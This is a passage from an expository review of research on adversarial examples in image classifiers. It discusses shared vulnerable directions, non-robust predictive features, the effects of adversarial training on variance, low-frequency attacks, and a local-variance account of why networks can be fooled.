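This suggests a weaker form of the account, in which a network's sensitivity falls towards the tail, but more slowly than the variance of the images does. The tail would then have little influence on how the network labels clean images, but an attacker could still gain by using it. The perturbations measured in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* fit this pattern.

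### The same directions serve classification and attack

Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether a direction helps the network classify images or is a by-product of training. To study this, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, looked for directions that affect many images in the same way. For each class, they used DeepFool to find points on the class boundary and averaged the boundary's curvature at those points. Moving along the most strongly curved directions pushed nearly all images into or out of the class. For example, adding faint diamond stripes to a picture of a deer made a CIFAR-10 network label it a frog, and the same stripes had this effect on most other pictures.

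They then projected images onto subsets of these directions. A fairly small number of the most curved directions often sufficed to preserve the network's decisions, while the flattest had little effect. The perturbations from several attacks fell mostly along the directions most useful for classification.

Jetley and colleagues also confined DeepFool to various subspaces. On MNIST and the CIFAR datasets, it needed the smallest perturbations in the subspaces where the images' projections were longest. Because they had subtracted the mean image, the average squared length of these projections equals the images' variance in the subspace. The attack was therefore easiest where images vary most, which counts against the low-variance account. But part of this pattern is automatic, because a larger subspace contains more of any image and also gives the attacker more directions to use.

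Their results are also evidence against overfitting as the cause. Accuracy on training images was almost the same as on test images along the most vulnerable directions, and differed noticeably only along less vulnerable ones. This weakens Tanay and Griffin's explanation of the tilt, but not Bhagoji and colleagues' argument, which doesn't depend on overfitting.

In another experiment, Jetley and colleagues removed fine detail from ImageNet pictures by shrinking them from 227 to 100 pixels across and enlarging them again. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. The network probably used some of the lost detail, although it may also have done worse because it had never trained on blurred pictures. DeepFool perturbations made for the original pictures succeeded 42% of the time instead of always, or 88% of the time when made ten times as large. An attack designed for the shrunken pictures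 was as effective as before, so the network was still vulnerable without the fine detail.

All these networks were undefended. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) recommends repeating the analysis on defended networks, because a single perturbation makes them predict a wider range of wrong labels.

### Features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether attacks exploit patterns that help to classify new images. They define a feature as any function $f$ of an image, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, the feature's usefulness is

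$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right].$$

A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker changes every image in the worst possible way within a set limit.

A whitened coordinate, $z_i/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, is a feature in this sense. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can shift it by as much as $\epsilon/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so its usefulness in the worst case is

$$\rho_i - \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

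Usefulness can't exceed 1, so a component whose standard deviation is less than $\epsilon$ is never robust. Ilyas and colleagues allowed a distortion of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so no component with a variance below 0.25 is robust at that distortion. That threshold is 25,000 times the tail variance assumed in the earlier calculations. Any low-variance component that predicts the label is therefore a non-robust feature. Components with higher variance can also be non-robust. For example, if a component has a standard deviation of 1 and a usefulness of 0.1, a perturbation longer than 0.1 is enough to make it misleading.

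In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it a chosen label, then gave the image that label. The images looked unchanged to a person, so the labels looked wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones, using both CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
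|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class given another class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, the visible content of each image pointed to the wrong answer, yet the network learned enough from the perturbations to score well above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict labels in ordinary images. This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation that these attacks come from overfitting to a few training images.

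Attacks can also work without exploiting predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images from which a network could not learn to classify ordinary ones. Predictive features are therefore one source of vulnerability, and there may be others.

The experiment also doesn't show which components contain the predictive patterns. Yin and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures containing only the high frequencies, and accuracy exceeded 50% even though people could barely see what remained. The tail of a photograph can evidently contain a good deal of information about its label, like the second direction in the earlier example, but networks trained on complete pictures may rely on that information less.

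### What adversarial training changes

If dependence on the tail makes networks vulnerable, then training them to resist attacks should reduce that dependence. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple model. Suppose that two classes are normally distributed around the means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same variances $\lambda_i$ within each class along directions $i = 1, \dots, d$. The most accurate classifier gives direction $i$ the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$. An attack increases the loss by

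$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\lambda_i}{C\lambda_i - 1}\right)^2 - d,$$

where $C$ sets the attacker's penalty for long perturbations and $C\lambda_i$ must exceed 1. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all directions have the same variance. With $C = 10$ and two directions of variance 1, the increase is 0.47. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, it is 3.1, nearly all of it from the second direction.

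Training against attacks leaves the learned means unchanged but replaces each variance with a larger one:

$$\lambda_i' = \frac{\lambda_i}{2} + a + \sqrt{a\lambda_i + \frac{\lambda_i^2}{4}}.$$

The constant $a$ grows with the strength of the attacks used in training. If $a = 0.1$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, while a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The weight on the high-variance direction falls by 16% and the weight on the low-variance direction by 93%. The constant that practitioners add before whitening has a similar effect.

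Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, conjectured that adversarial training also removes the tilt of the boundary in deep networks. They trained ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also trained a generative network on each dataset to compress images into a short code and reconstruct them, and used its reconstruction $\pi(x)$ as the projection of $x$ onto the data. The distance

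$$d_\pi(x) = \|x - \pi(x)\|_2$$

then measures how far an image lies from the data.

On all three datasets, adversarial images made for adversarially trained networks had smaller distances than those made for ordinary networks. Stronger attacks during training reduced the distances further. In a toy problem with two normally distributed classes, the decision boundary leaned along the low-variance direction after ordinary training and straightened after adversarial training.

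This agrees with the low-variance account but does not establish it. Kim and colleagues measured the distance to what a generative network can reproduce, not the variance along a direction. Bouman and Heskes showed that such networks can sometimes reproduce inputs far from any real data. The toy problem is also limited, because Ilyas and colleagues noted that in more than two dimensions, adversarial training doesn't always bring a classifier closer to the line between the class means.

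Frequency measurements give more direct support. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. PGD perturbations against the trained network had a spectrum like that of ordinary photographs. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96.3% to 87.3%, as expected if the network had stopped using some useful information.

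But a network can resist high-frequency attacks and remain vulnerable to attacks at other frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked ImageNet networks while restricting the perturbation to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. The low-frequency attacks always worked best. When each colour value could change by up to 16/255, enough for people to see, an adversarially trained network was about as vulnerable to these attacks as an undefended one. Adversarial training didn't have this weakness on CIFAR-10, which Sharma and colleagues attributed to the narrower range of frequencies in such small pictures.

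Their results on the undefended network are also relevant to the tail, because an unrestricted attack did better there than a low-frequency one. The remaining frequencies therefore helped the attacker. Adversarial training seems to have removed much of that extra vulnerability while leaving most of the low-frequency vulnerability.

### Variance inside the network

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, changed the variances of hidden layers and measured the effect on attacks. They started from a study of mouse visual cortex, which found that the variance along the $n$th principal component of neural activity was roughly proportional to $1/n$. They added a term to the training loss that pushed a network's hidden layers towards the same pattern from the tenth component onwards. All their experiments used MNIST.

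In a network with one hidden layer, this made both FGSM and PGD less successful. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, whitening the second layer made the network easier to fool, and restoring the $1/n$ pattern in the last layer didn't reverse this. Without whitening, applying the pattern to the last layer alone didn't help either, but applying it to all three layers did. In a convolutional network, applying it to the last layer was enough.

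The harm from whitening fits the low-variance account, because whitening magnifies components that would otherwise have little effect on later layers. The benefit of the $1/n$ pattern is harder to explain. In the network with one hidden layer, ordinary training had concentrated the variance in fewer components, so the added term spread it more widely, yet the network still became more robust. Shrinking the hidden tail therefore does not reliably improve robustness.

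The $1/n$ pattern isn't necessary for resisting attacks either. Nassar and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. These networks resisted attacks better, although their hidden layers didn't follow the pattern. Variance may matter mostly because it affects how strongly the output responds to small input changes, which this penalty controls directly.

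### Low-variance directions around each image

The best defence of the low-variance account is that PCA on a whole dataset may find the wrong low-variance directions. It finds one set of directions for all images, but if the images lie near a curved surface, the directions in which they hardly vary can differ from one image to the next.

Suppose one class of points lies near a circle of radius 1 and another near a concentric circle of radius 1.05. Within each class, the radius has a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier with its boundary at 1.025 makes about 0.6% errors, and an attacker can defeat it by moving a typical point 0.025 outwards or inwards. Near any single point, its class varies least in this radial direction. But across the whole dataset the standard deviation is about 0.73 in every direction, so PCA finds no low-variance component, and neither a tail detector nor a projection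 would stop the attack.

The two kinds of variance are related. Divide a dataset into small neighbourhoods $N$ of similar images. The variance along a direction $u$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(u^\top x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(u^\top x \mid N)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[u^\top x \mid N]\right).$$

The first term is the average variance within neighbourhoods, and the second is the variance between their means. A direction with low variance over the whole dataset must also have low variance within the average neighbourhood. But a direction with low variance within neighbourhoods can have high variance over the whole dataset, because the neighbourhoods' means can be far apart along it. Discarding the tail of dataset-wide PCA therefore removes only some of the directions that are dangerous under the local version.

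This version makes several predictions:

- Attacks on ordinary networks should put more of their length into locally low-variance directions than random noise does. The comparison with noise is essential, because in a space of thousands of dimensions almost any change moves an image away from the data.
- An attack confined to the surface of the data should need much more distortion, and the result should begin to resemble another class.
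- Adversarial training should reduce a network's sensitivity to changes that leave the surface.
- Projecting an image onto the surface near it should make even a fixed convolutional network harder to fool, including for an attacker who knows about the projection.

Kim and colleagues' distances agree with the prediction about adversarial training. The failure of dataset-wide projection on convolutional networks is equally compatible with the local version of the account and with the view that low variance doesn't matter.

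Jetley and colleagues found vulnerable directions that are shared across images, which limits how local the explanation can be. If each image had its own unrelated set of vulnerable directions, one striped pattern would not make the classifier label most images as frogs. A shared direction could still have low variance around each image and high variance across the dataset, but their experiments didn't measure local variance.

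Local variance is hard to measure from the images alone. PCA on the 100 nearest neighbours of a CIFAR-10 image can find at most 99 directions with any variance. It would assign zero variance to the other 2,973, whether or not images vary along them. A generative network avoids this problem by learning from all the images, but the estimate then depends on how well the network has learned the surface.
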